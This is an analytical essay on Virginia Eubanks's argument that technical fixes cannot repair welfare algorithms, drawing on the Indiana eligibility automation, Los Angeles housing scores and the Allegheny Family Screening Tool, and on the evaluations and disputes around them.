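# Virginia Eubanks's case against technical fixes for unfair welfare algorithms

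## Eubanks and the three welfare systems she studied

Virginia Eubanks is an American political scientist and investigative journalist who teaches at the University at Albany, State University of New York. Her best-known book, *Automating Inequality* (2018), is about the software that American public agencies use to decide who gets welfare benefits, who gets housing and which families child-protection investigators visit. Eubanks thinks the fault lies in what these systems are for, and that it would remain after the repairs many people propose, which are to correct the software's bias, publish how it works or feed it better data. She bases her case on three systems, in Indiana, in Los Angeles and in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

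### Career and method

Eubanks came to the subject mainly through organising, though she had also worked in the technology business. In the mid-1990s she wrote web pages on contract for the technology publisher CNET and organised for economic justice in the San Francisco Bay Area. In UVA Data Points' *A Conversation with Virginia Eubanks* (2023), a podcast interview from 2019, she recalled that people around her talked about making their first million while the city's public housing disappeared. In 1997 she moved to Troy, a small city in upstate New York. The region launched a development plan called Tech Valley that year, and she heard the same promises again.

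Eubanks was a welfare-rights organiser for 15 years. In Troy she also began a long project with 90 poor and working-class women who lived at a YWCA. She used participatory action research, in which the people under study help to frame the questions and do the research. Four years of that work became *Digital Dead End* (2011), a book about information technology and women's poverty. The usual worry at the time was the "digital divide", poor people's lack of access to computers. Eubanks writes in her *Curriculum Vitae* that she meant the book to replace that idea with an account of how technology contributes to inequality and political oppression. She traces *Automating Inequality* to a conversation in 2000 with a young mother on public assistance. As Eubanks told Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school radio programme, the woman said that middle-class people should watch what was happening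 to mothers like her because "they're coming for you next".

Eubanks did more than 100 interviews for *Automating Inequality*. She talked to the systems' developers, administrators, policymakers and legal-aid lawyers, but in each place she started with the people who saw themselves as the system's targets. Many of them went on record under their own names while still depending on the agency. This gives the book detail that an official evaluation would probably lack. Eubanks acknowledged to NPR, in *'Automating Inequality'*, that she could have portrayed three other systems that delivered services well, and said she had wanted to bring in voices missing from the debate. Cases chosen that way can show how a system harms someone, but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

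### Indiana: automated eligibility

In 2006 Indiana's governor signed a $1.4 billion contract with a group of companies, including IBM, to automate decisions about who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), cash assistance and food stamps. Until then, each local caseworker had looked after a set of families, often for years. Online forms and regional call centres replaced the local work of about 1,500 caseworkers. Staff at the centres, who often worked 50 or 100 miles from their homes, handled whatever task came next in a computer queue instead of following particular families.

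Caseworkers told Eubanks that the change made their local knowledge useless. Previously, a caseworker who had to turn down a food stamp application could mention the food pantry in town and add that it ran short late in the month. One caseworker, Jane Porter Gresham, said that if she had wanted to work in a factory, she would have done so. She eventually retired. Eubanks suspects that the change was partly intended to break the tie between caseworkers and families. She told NPR that the governor kept citing a single case in which two caseworkers had colluded with recipients to steal about $8,000.

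The forms were long, and a mistake on one by the applicant, the state or the contractor could end an application. The official reason was "failure to cooperate" in establishing eligibility, which did not tell the applicant what had gone wrong. In the first three years the state denied more than a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before. These figures don't show what share of applications was denied. The period ran into the 2008 recession, when more people would have been applying anyway, so automation may not account for the whole increase. The figures also leave out people who gave up. Lindsey Kidwell, who fought to get her Medicaid back and won, later told Eubanks that she probably qualified again after a divorce but would never go through another application.

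Eubanks most often tells the story of Omega Young, a Black woman from Evansville. In the autumn of 2008 Young received a letter asking her to recertify for Medicaid by telephone. She was in hospital with ovarian cancer and called the local office to say she could not keep the appointment. The state cut her off for failing to cooperate. She lost her medication, her food stamps and her free transport to medical appointments, and she could not pay her rent. She died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day. Eubanks notes that Young's family blames the state for needless suffering before her death, but not for the death itself.

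The Indiana contract is over. The governor cancelled it three years into a ten-year term, by which time the companies had collected $437 million.

### Los Angeles: a score for housing

When Eubanks was writing, about 58,000 people in Los Angeles County were homeless, three-quarters of them without any shelter, and the available housing covered only a small part of the need. The Coordinated Entry System, which its promoters called the Match.com of homeless services, began in 2013 and was meant to get that housing to the people who needed it most.

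The Los Angeles system used a survey built around a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. According to the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *CES Individuals Survey Packet*, the questionnaire is meant for triage and recommends the type of permanent housing that best suits the person answering. The answers produce a vulnerability score, which helps decide who gets priority.

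Eubanks writes that, to measure vulnerability, the survey asked about unprotected sex, running drugs for money, open arrest warrants and thoughts of harming oneself or others. By her account, 168 agencies could see the responses, and the police could get some of the information by asking verbally, without a warrant. Homeless people she interviewed, including Gary Boatwright, felt that they were incriminating themselves for a slightly better chance of housing. Those who didn't get housing stayed on the street, where they could be arrested for ordinary acts such as drinking a beer or storing belongings. If they went to jail, the system counted that time as housing, and their score could fall.

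Eubanks credits the designers with good intentions. Her complaint resembles that of the public-interest lawyer Gary Blasi, whom she quotes as saying that homelessness is "a carpentry problem," not a systems engineering problem.

Los Angeles still runs the Coordinated Entry System, but an April 2026 notice for *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* announces a 19-item questionnaire that replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults. On 1 July 2026, the Los Angeles County Department of Homeless Services and Housing also took over county funding that three other bodies had administered, according to its *LA County Successfully Completes Transition of County-Funded Homeless Services Contracts* (2026).

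### Allegheny County: a score for families

Most of the later argument concerns the third system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). It is a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses past records to score how likely a person or family is to have a given outcome. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) hired a team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan, then at Auckland University of Technology, to build the tool, and began using it in August 2016. It cost about $1.2 million, including two outside evaluations.

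The tool informs one decision, whether to investigate a report of child maltreatment. The county calls investigating a report "screening in." Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of some reports. County staff can choose whether to investigate the rest, which are called "general protective services" reports. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) explains that this category covers neglect, truancy and parents' substance use. In 2017, 11,751 of the 15,768 reports the county received were in this category.

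Allegheny County DHS (2024) sets out what happens on a call:

1. Someone reports a concern. The call screener takes down the allegation and the names of the children and adults involved, checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds anyone else in the household.
2. The screener cross-checks the names against the county's data warehouse. In Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) the county put the number of linked sources at 21, among them child-welfare records, publicly funded mental-health and addiction services, and bookings in the county jail.
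3. With a click, the screener runs the model. It takes more than 100 facts about each child's case, multiplies each by a weight, and turns the total into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, so if one child scores 12 and another 16, the screen shows 16. About one report in ten got no score in early 2017, because the warehouse held too little on the people involved.
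4. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. If the family is screened in, the investigator never sees the score.

The county at first labelled reports with the highest scores "mandatory" screen-ins, though supervisors could override the label and often did. Under the first version of the tool, in use until November 2018, staff investigated only 61% of these reports, compared with 31% of those with low scores. Today, if a report scores 18 or more and there is a child under 16 in the home, the software shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number and makes investigation the default, which a supervisor can still overrule. A matching "low-risk protocol" makes screening out the default. In 2019 it applied to scores below 11 where every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024 the county had extended it to scores up to 12 and children as young as seven. The county can therefore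 change how a score affects a family without changing the model.

To produce the score, the model predicts whether a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. This event is a proxy for abuse, because the county has no direct record of whether a child has suffered it. The first version also predicted a second proxy, whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Allegheny County DHS's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". As of October 2026, the page still described the tool as in use.

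### The usual remedies

Suppose that a system like this treats one group worse than another. Researchers and agencies usually reach for one of three remedies.

Debiasing means adjusting the data, the model or the cut-off for action until a chosen measure of fairness, called a fairness metric, comes out more equal between groups. One of the simplest is the false positive rate, which is the share of people the model flags among those to whom the predicted event would not have happened. In an invented example, a model scores 1,000 Black and 1,000 white children whom no judge would ever remove from home. If it gives a top score to 200 of the Black children and 100 of the white children, the false positive rates are 20% and 10%. An engineer could narrow the gap by dropping a variable that tracks race or by raising the cut-off. But with a higher cut-off, the model also misses more children who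 are in danger, and those misses are false negatives. Eubanks said in a talk reported by Harvard Law School that, with the AFST, families feared false positives while the screeners worried about false negatives.

The choice of metric matters when comparing the AFST's results by race. Up to the end of 2017, 47% of Black children and 39% of white children got a high score (15 to 20). Finding out how many were wrongly flagged requires data on later outcomes. Rittenhouse (2026) examines the tool using both kinds of error rate. A third measure is how well the model ranks children within each group. For the second version, the county reported an "area under the curve" of about 74% for Black children and 77% for others. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home above a randomly chosen child who was not; guessing would give 50%. Leaving race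 out of the model, as the county does, does not guarantee equal results on any of these measures because, as the county acknowledges, other variables, such as criminal-justice history, are correlated with race.

Transparency means letting outsiders see how the model works. Allegheny County has gone further than many agencies would. An appendix to the county DHS's methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), lists the weighted variables in the tool's second version. A variable's weight is the number that determines how much it raises or lowers a score.

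The last remedy is better data, which can mean correcting errors, adding missing records or replacing a poor proxy. For the second version of the AFST, the county added birth records and dropped public-benefits data, because the current feeds no longer matched the older data used to build the model. It also stopped predicting repeat reports, because they tracked serious abuse less closely than removals did and because reporting was the step at which Black children were most overrepresented. Los Angeles revised its survey for a related reason. A public committee had asked in 2018 for research into whether the questions worked against Black people, according to the *CESTTRR Final Report* (2023), a study of the survey.

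All of these are technical fixes because they change a model, its data or its documentation, but not the programme's purpose. Allegheny County still sorts families for investigation even when it uses a better proxy, and Los Angeles still ranks people for scarce housing even when it asks different questions. Eubanks objects to the sorting itself, which she calls a "digital poorhouse" after the nineteenth-century institutions for the destitute.

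### Work since the book

Her latest book, published on 11 August 2026, is a memoir, *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving*. In October 2015 a gang beat her partner, J., across the street from their home in Troy, and a second attack followed within two months. In its review, Kirkus Reviews describes the more than eight years of caregiving that followed, during which Eubanks developed post-traumatic stress disorder of her own. Eubanks counts suspended health insurance and endless paperwork among the couple's setbacks, though welfare bureaucracy is not the book's subject.

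She returns to automated welfare in *Not a Number*, a collection of oral histories that she edited with Andrea Quijada, an educator in Albuquerque. Haymarket Books lists its publication date as 26 January 2027 and says it contains sixteen first-person narratives from nine countries. María Medina, in Colombia, lost her health care and income support when a change to a classification algorithm moved her out of the category "poor". John Otajar, an elder in rural Uganda, could not get social benefits because administrators had recorded his birth date incorrectly. Kim and Kevin Stipes tell their story from Indiana.

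## Why Eubanks thinks better design cannot repair these systems

Eubanks starts with the county poorhouse, where she thinks American poor relief took on a punitive purpose in the nineteenth century. She thinks the agencies now buying software still pursue that purpose. If she is right, an engineer who makes the software more accurate only helps them pursue a purpose they should abandon.

### From the poorhouse to the database

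Counties across the United States ran more than 1,000 poorhouses. In *Virginia Eubanks, Automating Inequality* (Lebkowsky and Davidow, 2018), an online discussion of her book, Eubanks explains that people who entered a poorhouse gave up the right to vote, hold office or marry, and often gave up their children too. In some years as many as 30% of residents died. She thinks this was deliberate, meant to make relief so frightening that only the most desperate would ask for it.

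Officials also separated the "impotent" poor, whom they considered unable to work because of age, illness or disability, from the "able" poor, whom they suspected of shirking. Eubanks told CityLab (2018) that this distinction turned public assistance into a "moral thermometer", a way of measuring who deserves help, rather than a minimum level of support for everyone.

Later reformers collected data to do the measuring. In 1884 Josephine Shaw Lowell, a founder of New York's Charity Organization Society, argued that giving relief without first investigating applicants' morals encouraged idleness. Her movement, known as scientific charity, had police officers check applicants' stories with neighbours, shopkeepers, doctors and clergy. Eubanks tells this history in Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse* and traces today's flood of data about poor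 families back to it.

Eubanks had expected to find that welfare offices computerised in the 1980s or 1990s. Documents in the New York State Archives date the change to the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the welfare-rights movement was winning Supreme Court cases and opening the rolls to people whom officials had wrongly kept out, especially women of colour and never-married mothers. Nearly half of the people below the poverty line received cash assistance at that time, compared with fewer than one in ten by 2018. In *The High-Tech Poorhouse*, a Jacobin interview (Adler-Bell, 2018), Eubanks calls the new technology part of a backlash. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much computers contributed to the decline. Eubanks also points to a recession and a reaction against the civil rights movement in the same years, and either could have shrunk the rolls without computers.

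Eubanks calls these inherited assumptions "deep social programming", comparing them to old code that keeps running underneath a newer program. In *Automating Inequality* she writes that the resulting "digital poorhouse" deters poor people from claiming aid, polices their work, spending, sexuality and parenting, tries to predict their behaviour, and punishes those who do not comply.

A tool's history can't establish what it is for today, so Eubanks also needs evidence from the systems themselves. Her most direct evidence comes from Indiana. In *Episode #181* of a policy podcast, she told Schwabish that the contract measured how fast staff got off the phone and how many cases they closed, but not whether their decisions were correct. A punitive purpose is harder to find in Los Angeles or Allegheny County, where the designers wanted to house vulnerable people and protect children.

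### Why she chose good tools

That difficulty is part of why Eubanks picked them. She told Adler-Bell that she had arranged the three cases in order of difficulty, because readers reject Indiana too easily. In *Virginia Eubanks, Automating Inequality* (Davidow, Eubanks and McCorduck, 2018), a later part of the same online discussion, she wrote that Los Angeles and Allegheny County had some of the best systems in the country. Their designers had done what progressive critics of algorithms ask for. They were mostly open about how the tools worked, kept them under public control, and used some participatory design, in which people outside the technical team help to shape the tool. In her view, the tools still profile and punish the poor, so careless design can't be the explanation. She called Allegheny the "worst best-case scenario" and the AFST one of the most dangerous things she had ever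 seen.

This is a sensible way to test the usual remedies, because if a careful project fails, telling the next team to be careful won't help much. But two cases can't show that every careful project would fail, and Eubanks overstated how much Allegheny County had done. She told Adler-Bell in January 2018 that the county was completely transparent. A month later, in a public reply to county officials (Eubanks 2018), she called it only partially transparent because it had not released the variable weights. A defender of technical fixes could fairly answer that the county had not yet tried all of them.

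Eubanks also compares a neutral tool to a car without gears in San Francisco. She says nobody should be surprised when it crashes in a landscape full of steep inequalities. But she also draws design advice from this comparison. She wants builders to put the gears in, "either technically or in policy", so that a fair result does not depend on anyone's good intentions.

### What the records leave out

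Debiasing and better data both depend on records, and Allegheny County's records cover some families much more fully than others. A parent who gets addiction treatment through a public programme appears in the county's data warehouse, while one who pays a private clinic does not. In *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families*, an extract from her book that Wired printed in January 2018, Eubanks reports that a quarter of the variables in the first AFST, such as the use of food stamps, directly measured poverty. Another quarter measured contact with juvenile probation or with the child-welfare agency itself.

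An invented example shows why this is hard to repair. Suppose a child suffers harm in 50 of 1,000 poor families and in 50 of 1,000 better-off families. Public agencies have more contact with the poor families, so they record 40 of the 50 cases there and only 10 of the 50 among the better-off.

| Invented figures | Poor families | Better-off families |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
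| Families with real harm | 50 | 50 |
| Cases in the records | 40 | 10 |
| Risk according to the records | 4% | 1% |
| Actual risk | 5% | 5% |
| Cases missing from the records | 10 | 40 |

A model that fits these records will rate the poor families as four times as risky as the better-off ones, although the actual risk is equal. Suppose the model flags exactly the 50 recorded cases, and an auditor checks it for fairness using the same records. The auditor finds no false positives or false negatives in either group, so the model looks perfectly fair, but it has missed 20% of the harm in poor families and 80% of the harm in better-off ones.

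Debiasing does not recover the missing cases. An engineer could make the model flag 40 families in each group, but would have to pick another 30 better-off families from the 990 with no recorded harm. With nothing to guide the choice, those 30 would include about one of the 40 hidden cases. Investigators would visit the other 29 families for no reason.

The example simplifies by assuming that harm is equally common in both groups. Eubanks agrees that the hardships of poverty hurt children, so part of a real gap in scores could be accurate. The real comparison is also messier because the county scores only families that someone has reported. Every poor family flagged in the example had a child who did suffer harm, so the example shows how missing records alone lead to uneven scrutiny, but not why a tool would flag a harmless parent.

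Eubanks points to the first AFST's proxy outcomes, repeat reports and removals from home, which are both decisions that people make about families. About three-quarters of child-welfare investigations concern neglect, which can mean too little food, unsafe housing or a child left alone while a parent works. If officials sometimes mistake poverty for neglect, a model trained on their decisions will repeat the mistake. Parents told Eubanks that the system confused "parenting while poor with poor parenting".

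She saw something like this in November 2016, when she and Pat Gordon, a call screener, looked at two reports and guessed the model's scores. One concerned a six-year-old boy, whom Eubanks calls Stephen. His mother suspected that somebody had abused him, and a homeless-services agency had made a second report within two weeks. The other concerned Krzysztof, a 14-year-old living in a cold, cluttered house, whose family had a long history with county programmes. Eubanks guessed 4 for Stephen and 6 for Krzysztof, but the model gave them 5 and 14. Two cases are too few to judge the model's accuracy, but they show how a family's long record can outweigh a worrying allegation.

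Race presents a similar problem. Eubanks cites a 2010 study of the county that found people reported Black and biracial families about three and a half times as often as white families. Staff then screened in 69% of cases involving Black and biracial children and 65% of those involving white children. Even a tool that made screeners perfectly even-handed would leave most of the disparity in place. Eubanks adds that removing the screeners' discretion could make the disparity worse, because a screener can discount a prejudiced call.

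The county could fill the gaps in its data by also collecting private records. Erin Dalton, who ran its data office, told Eubanks that she would love to have private insurance data but was unlikely to get it. Eubanks thinks the professional middle class would not accept this. Even if they did, the county would be correcting the bias by putting everyone under surveillance.

### Opening up the model

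Technologists and administrators in all three places told Eubanks that the new tools increased transparency. Nobody can see inside a caseworker's head, they said, but data can reveal patterns in the caseworker's decisions. In a passage from her book that Carrigan reproduces in *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent*, Eubanks replies that she is troubled by a philosophy that "sees human beings as unknowable black boxes and machines as transparent". She thinks agencies that treat their staff as unreadable give up on people's ability to explain themselves, argue and improve.

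Eubanks argues that a tool moves discretion to other people, though she doesn't deny that caseworkers discriminate. In Allegheny County, she says, discretion moved from the mostly working-class women in the call centre to an international team of economists and data analysts, who chose which outcome to predict and which data to accept. This is a good reason to question the modellers' choices, but it doesn't show that the call screeners made better ones. The modellers' choices may even be easier to challenge, if the agency publishes them.

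In her February 2018 reply, Eubanks asked the county to release the AFST's variable weights, because an outsider cannot tell from a list of variables whether, say, mental-health treatment raises or lowers a family's score. She wrote in Scientific American that any digital system making decisions in a democracy should be transparent and accountable, and that the field had so far managed, at best, small improvements to "systems with questionable social benefit". In her view, then, disclosure is necessary, but an agency that publishes everything may still be running a system it should not have.

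### Empathy override

All the designers Eubanks met defended their tools as triage, saying that there was not enough help for everyone and someone had to make hard choices. She told Schwabish that the word is wrong because triage suits a temporary emergency in which more help is coming. American governments have spent decades cutting public assistance, so she calls what the tools do "digital rationing".

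Eubanks calls the psychological side of this "empathy override". A machine makes a decision that people would find too painful to make themselves, so they stop feeling responsible for it. Her example is a Los Angeles caseworker with a handful of homes to offer 58,000 homeless people. She told Knowledge at Wharton that she would not want to make that choice, but she doesn't want to give it to a computer "so we can avoid its human costs" either. In another interview, This Is Hell!'s *Empathy override*, she said that these tools and the politics of austerity had developed together and relied on each other.

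This part of Eubanks's argument has the least evidence behind it. She presents it as a fear and does not measure whether scoring systems make officials or voters less willing to spend. *Let Them Eat Efficiency*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes her remark that Los Angeles residents had agreed to pay a little more to address homelessness, so the ranking had not ended public concern. The review also describes the earlier allocation of housing as haphazard, sometimes rewarding "the most functional people", and suggests that the new system may better reach those in most urgent need. As long as homes are scarce, someone has to choose who gets them, and leaving that choice to a tired caseworker is not obviously kinder than using a score.

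Eubanks is more convincing when she says that software gets credit for improvements that came from spending. Admirers of Georgia State University told her that it had used predictive analytics to help struggling students graduate. She looked into it and told EdSurge that the university had also hired 43 advisers and increased advising appointments from 1,000 to 52,000 a year. The predictions may well have helped the new advisers decide whom to see, but they would have been of little use without the advisers.

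### Two questions and an oath

Eubanks asks designers two questions. Does the tool increase the self-determination of poor and working people, meaning their power to make the important decisions in their own lives? Would anyone tolerate it if it were aimed at people who are not poor? She told EdSurge that if you can't answer yes, "you just shouldn't do it at all". She told Adler-Bell that a "no" to either question was enough to reject the tool.

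In the conclusion of *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks judges that none of the three systems meets this standard. Indiana clearly fails because the state took away people's caseworkers and left them to guess what they had done wrong. For Allegheny County, she asks readers to imagine the furor if officials wanted monthly reports from nannies, private therapists and luxury rehabilitation centres. Los Angeles is a less clear case. Some people told her that the Coordinated Entry System, which got them housed, was a gift from God, and a home surely gave them more control over their lives. The standard provides no way to weigh their gain against the losses of someone like Gary Boatwright, who answered the same questions and stayed on the street.

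Eubanks therefore says that nobody should build a tool that fails the test. Her verdict in the book implies that nobody should have built these three, but she did not press the point with the county. In her February 2018 reply, she calls the AFST "unjust and discriminatory" and asks for its weights and error rates, without asking officials to switch it off. Later academic writers on refusal, the position that agencies should reject or withdraw some systems rather than improve them, have taken up the more radical side of her argument.

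*Automating Inequality* also contains an Oath of Non-Harm for people who work with data, which Eubanks modelled on the Hippocratic oath and described to Adler-Bell as "a little bit silly". Designers who take it promise to treat people as experts in their own lives and to remove obstacles between people and the resources they need. They also promise to put informed consent ahead of convenience, and not to collect data for its own sake or design any system that overturns an established legal right of the poor. Most of the oath is about how to build systems well, so Eubanks expects the people who take it to keep building them.

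### Technology she supports

Eubanks said at a 2018 event that nothing inherent in automation makes it "another boot on the neck of the poor" (New America, *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse*, 2018). She told UVA Data Points that the danger comes from politics presented as neutral technology.

Eubanks's favourite counter-example is mRelief, a Chicago organisation that helps people find out whether they qualify for food stamps. She described New York's online application as about 20 screens of intrusive questions, followed by a button that sent everything to the state before applicants knew whether they were eligible. mRelief lets people answer questions by text message or online, keeps their answers anonymous while it checks eligibility, and tells them the result before asking whether to release their information. Eubanks calls this change in order profound because it lets people decide what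 happens to their family's data.

She would also like governments to use their data to find people who qualify for benefits but don't receive them. She argues that a state with the expertise to keep people off its programmes also has the expertise to enrol them, and the same record matching could serve either purpose.

In Allegheny County she worried about the opposite change of purpose. Officials assured her that they would never use the score to take children from their families. She asked the academics who had built the AFST what they would do if a new administration did exactly that. They said they would try to write a right to speak out into their contract. Eubanks wanted something stronger. She asked whether designers could install "kill switches" to stop a use they found morally reprehensible, though she wasn't sure this was possible. In Scientific American she called for the same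 kind of protection through policy, with the power to halt a harmful system and a clear route to redress for the people it had harmed.

### How much a punitive purpose rules out

All this, along with the details of her own cases, counts against the idea that technical fixes are useless wherever a programme has a punitive purpose. If Indiana's system had distinguished a missed appointment from a refusal to cooperate, Omega Young could have kept her Medicaid, whatever the governor thought of welfare. Los Angeles could have stopped asking homeless people about open warrants, which would have spared them a frightening choice even though it added no housing. Eubanks accepts this. She told CityLab that the systems need to do less harm in the meantime, and in her reply to the county she denied that child-welfare reform must wait until poverty is gone.

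A stronger case against repair would need to show that fixing a bad programme helps it survive. Indiana offers a little support for this. The system there failed so badly that angry residents, local governments and legislators of both parties pushed the governor to cancel the contract. A system that worked better but had the same purpose might have run for the full ten years. But this is a guess about one state, and it has the ugly implication that reformers should leave people to suffer under a bad system in the hope that it collapses.

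A programme can also have mixed purposes. Eubanks told Adler-Bell that the state has a responsibility to step in when caregivers do awful things to children, and that child-welfare agencies both help families and investigate them. A more accurate score might matter a great deal for a child in danger, so her argument is much stronger against a system designed to keep people off benefits than against one that does at least some legitimate protective work.

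Her later research gave her another reason to take design seriously. She told Alastalo and Järvinen in June 2022 (*Digitaalisen hyvinvointivaltion jäljillä*, 2023) that she had once blamed such failures on a lack of political will, but had since found places where the will existed. Spain's government, for instance, wanted to guarantee everyone a minimum income during the pandemic. It paid the new benefit to households, while an existing municipal benefit went to families. Carlos lived with about 20 relatives, who had been receiving several municipal benefits between them. Officials said that only his mother, as head of the household, could claim the national payment, and the municipality stopped paying because the national government had taken over. Eubanks was shocked that the designers had not known that poor families share houses.

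## The defence of the Allegheny tool and the evidence on it

Defenders of the Allegheny tool compare it with what hotline staff did before they had it. Until August 2016, screeners could search the county's records on a family but had little guidance on how to use them, and managers could not tell whether anyone had looked, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Screeners almost never learned what happened to the children afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes. An analysis cited on an older Allegheny County DHS web page found that staff were screening out 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Culhane (2017), in *Using Predictive Modeling to Improve Child Welfare Decision Making*, reported, crediting Erin Dalton at the county,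 that four in five of the children who died or nearly died from abuse had been the subject of a report that staff did not investigate.

These numbers are a good reason to try something new, but they don't show that the tool would do better. The county seems to have sorted the cases into "highest" and "lowest" risk using its own model. If so, the 27% measures how often screeners' decisions differed from the model's scores, and only the children's later histories could show which were right. The figure on deaths leaves out how many children died, how many similar reports staff turned down without anyone coming to harm, and whether the model would have given the dead children high scores.

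### The ethical review

Before the launch, the county asked Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at Berkeley, to review the plan. Their analysis appears in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). They argued that the county already decides every day which families to visit and makes mistakes in both directions, so the ethical question is whether the tool makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives. They thought it would, and concluded that there were "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure".

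Dare and Gambrill took biased data seriously. They described how police stop young Black men more often, find more offences as a result, and so feed a prediction model with evidence that young Black men are risky. They thought child welfare was different because a high score is followed by a visit from an investigator, who is supposed to find out the real level of risk and offer help. A family's past contact with the agency might inflate its score, but in their view the visit can correct the error.

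Their approval came with conditions. Any intervention had to be supportive rather than punitive, and as unintrusive as possible. Staff needed training in how often the score could be wrong. The county had to monitor the tool, offer services that worked, and not treat it as a chance to cut child-protection budgets.

The county accepted the review and answered that the "intervention" following from a score was the investigation itself. Eubanks and the tool's defenders disagree mainly about whether an investigation is a form of help or of policing. If it is help, sending one to a family that turns out to be fine wastes some time and causes some worry. Eubanks thinks it is policing, backed by the threat of losing a child, so a family wrongly chosen for one has already been harmed. Dare and Gambrill's contrast with police stops depends on investigations being help, and they offer little evidence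 for this beyond what the visits are designed to do.

The county called the reviewers independent, but Dare worked at the same university as Irene de Haan, a member of the team that built the tool, and had already written a favourable ethical analysis of such models for the New Zealand government in 2013. NCCPR, an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals of children, complains more generally that reviewers of these algorithms have sometimes co-authored papers with the modellers. None of this refutes the comparative argument, which is a good one. But when the reviewers claimed that the tool was more accurate, they were making a forecast, because no screener had yet used it on a live call.

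### The 2018 exchange

On 31 January 2018, sixteen days after Wired printed the extract from *Automating Inequality*, the county published an unsigned response. In it, the county said it had invited Eubanks into the agency in the interests of openness and that her piece contained "numerous inaccuracies". Eubanks replied on 16 February, addressing the county's objections and raising some of her own.

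The county objected to Eubanks's description of the tool as targeting poor families. Eubanks quoted Dalton as saying in an interview, "We definitely oversample the poor. All of the data systems we have are biased." Dalton had added that the data could still help to protect children. Both sides agree that the data oversample the poor, but the county took Eubanks's description as an accusation about its motives, when she was describing who ends up in the data.

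They also argued about whether using public services raises a family's score. By Eubanks's reading of the county's figures, it raises the score for 55% of families. This supports her case, since a majority of families would look riskier for having accepted public help. It also means that the services lowered the score or made no difference for the other 45%, so the model did not penalise every contact with the state. The figure doesn't show how large the increases were, or how the same families would have scored if they had paid for private help. Her argument about missing records depends on that second comparison.

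Eubanks could not check any of this herself because she did not have the variable weights, which she said the county and its contractors had refused to give her. The county later stated that the weights were available on request, and in 2019 it published the list for the second version of the tool. She was right to complain about the lack of access, and the county's later practice mostly addressed her complaint.

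Eubanks had also written that a high enough score automatically triggers an investigation, which the county called false because a supervisor could stop it. She replied that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. "Default" would have been a better word for this, but the county's own wording at the time supported her. On an older web page, it wrote that allegations with the highest scores "must be investigated", and its outside evaluators called these cases "auto screen-ins", though they added in a footnote that staff did not have to comply. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county wrote more carefully that screeners and supervisors keep discretion in all cases.

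Finally, Eubanks said the county had acknowledged that 30% of the highest-scoring cases were thrown out as baseless, and she called this unacceptable when a score could start an investigation. Whether that rate is too high depends on how often staff without the tool ordered investigations that proved baseless, and neither document gave that figure. She was also worried by a New York Times Magazine report that screeners would get less freedom to override the tool, and asked the county to disclose any such plans.

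### The first evaluation

The county paid two Stanford researchers, who had not built the tool, to measure its effects. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out reports that the county must investigate by law. They mainly used an interrupted time series, fitting a line to the monthly rates before the launch, then testing whether the rates jumped at the launch and whether the slope changed afterwards.

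The evaluators counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigation led to further action or somebody reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. Accuracy improved for children whom staff investigated, though part of the gain faded. It may have fallen slightly for those whom staff screened out. The gain lasted better for white children than for Black children, for whom there was no significant overall improvement compared with white children.

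The share of children investigated had been falling before the launch, and the tool largely stopped the decline. That effect was larger for Black children, so more of them may have faced an investigation than if the earlier trend had continued. Among the 11 screeners who handled enough calls both before and after the launch, the researchers found no significant change in consistency, but they warned that they had too little data to detect one.

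This modest result comes from people with no stake in the design and gives the county some support. It has little bearing on Eubanks's central claim, because the evaluation compares children by race and age and uses the poverty of a family's zip code only as a control. It also measures accuracy by further action and repeat reports, which Eubanks argues already reflect who gets watched.

### Racial disparities after the launch

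Rittenhouse and colleagues had more data and reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied 79,725 discretionary reports made between January 2010 and September 2019. Before the tool's launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. After the launch, this gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with comparable characteristics and scores, the gap had been 6.4 points and shrank by 3.1, or 48%.

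Most of the change came from the highest scores, 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points, about 65%. Investigation is usually the default for these cases. That default, which the county and Eubanks had argued over in 2018, seems to have accounted for much of the reduction by leaving screeners less room to treat Black and white families with the same score differently. Across all scores, the gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then partly came back, but the improvement lasted in the top group.

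To estimate the effect on removals from home, the researchers used reports that must be investigated by law as a control group, since the score could not affect whether those were investigated. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. This estimate is less certain than the one for investigations and is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

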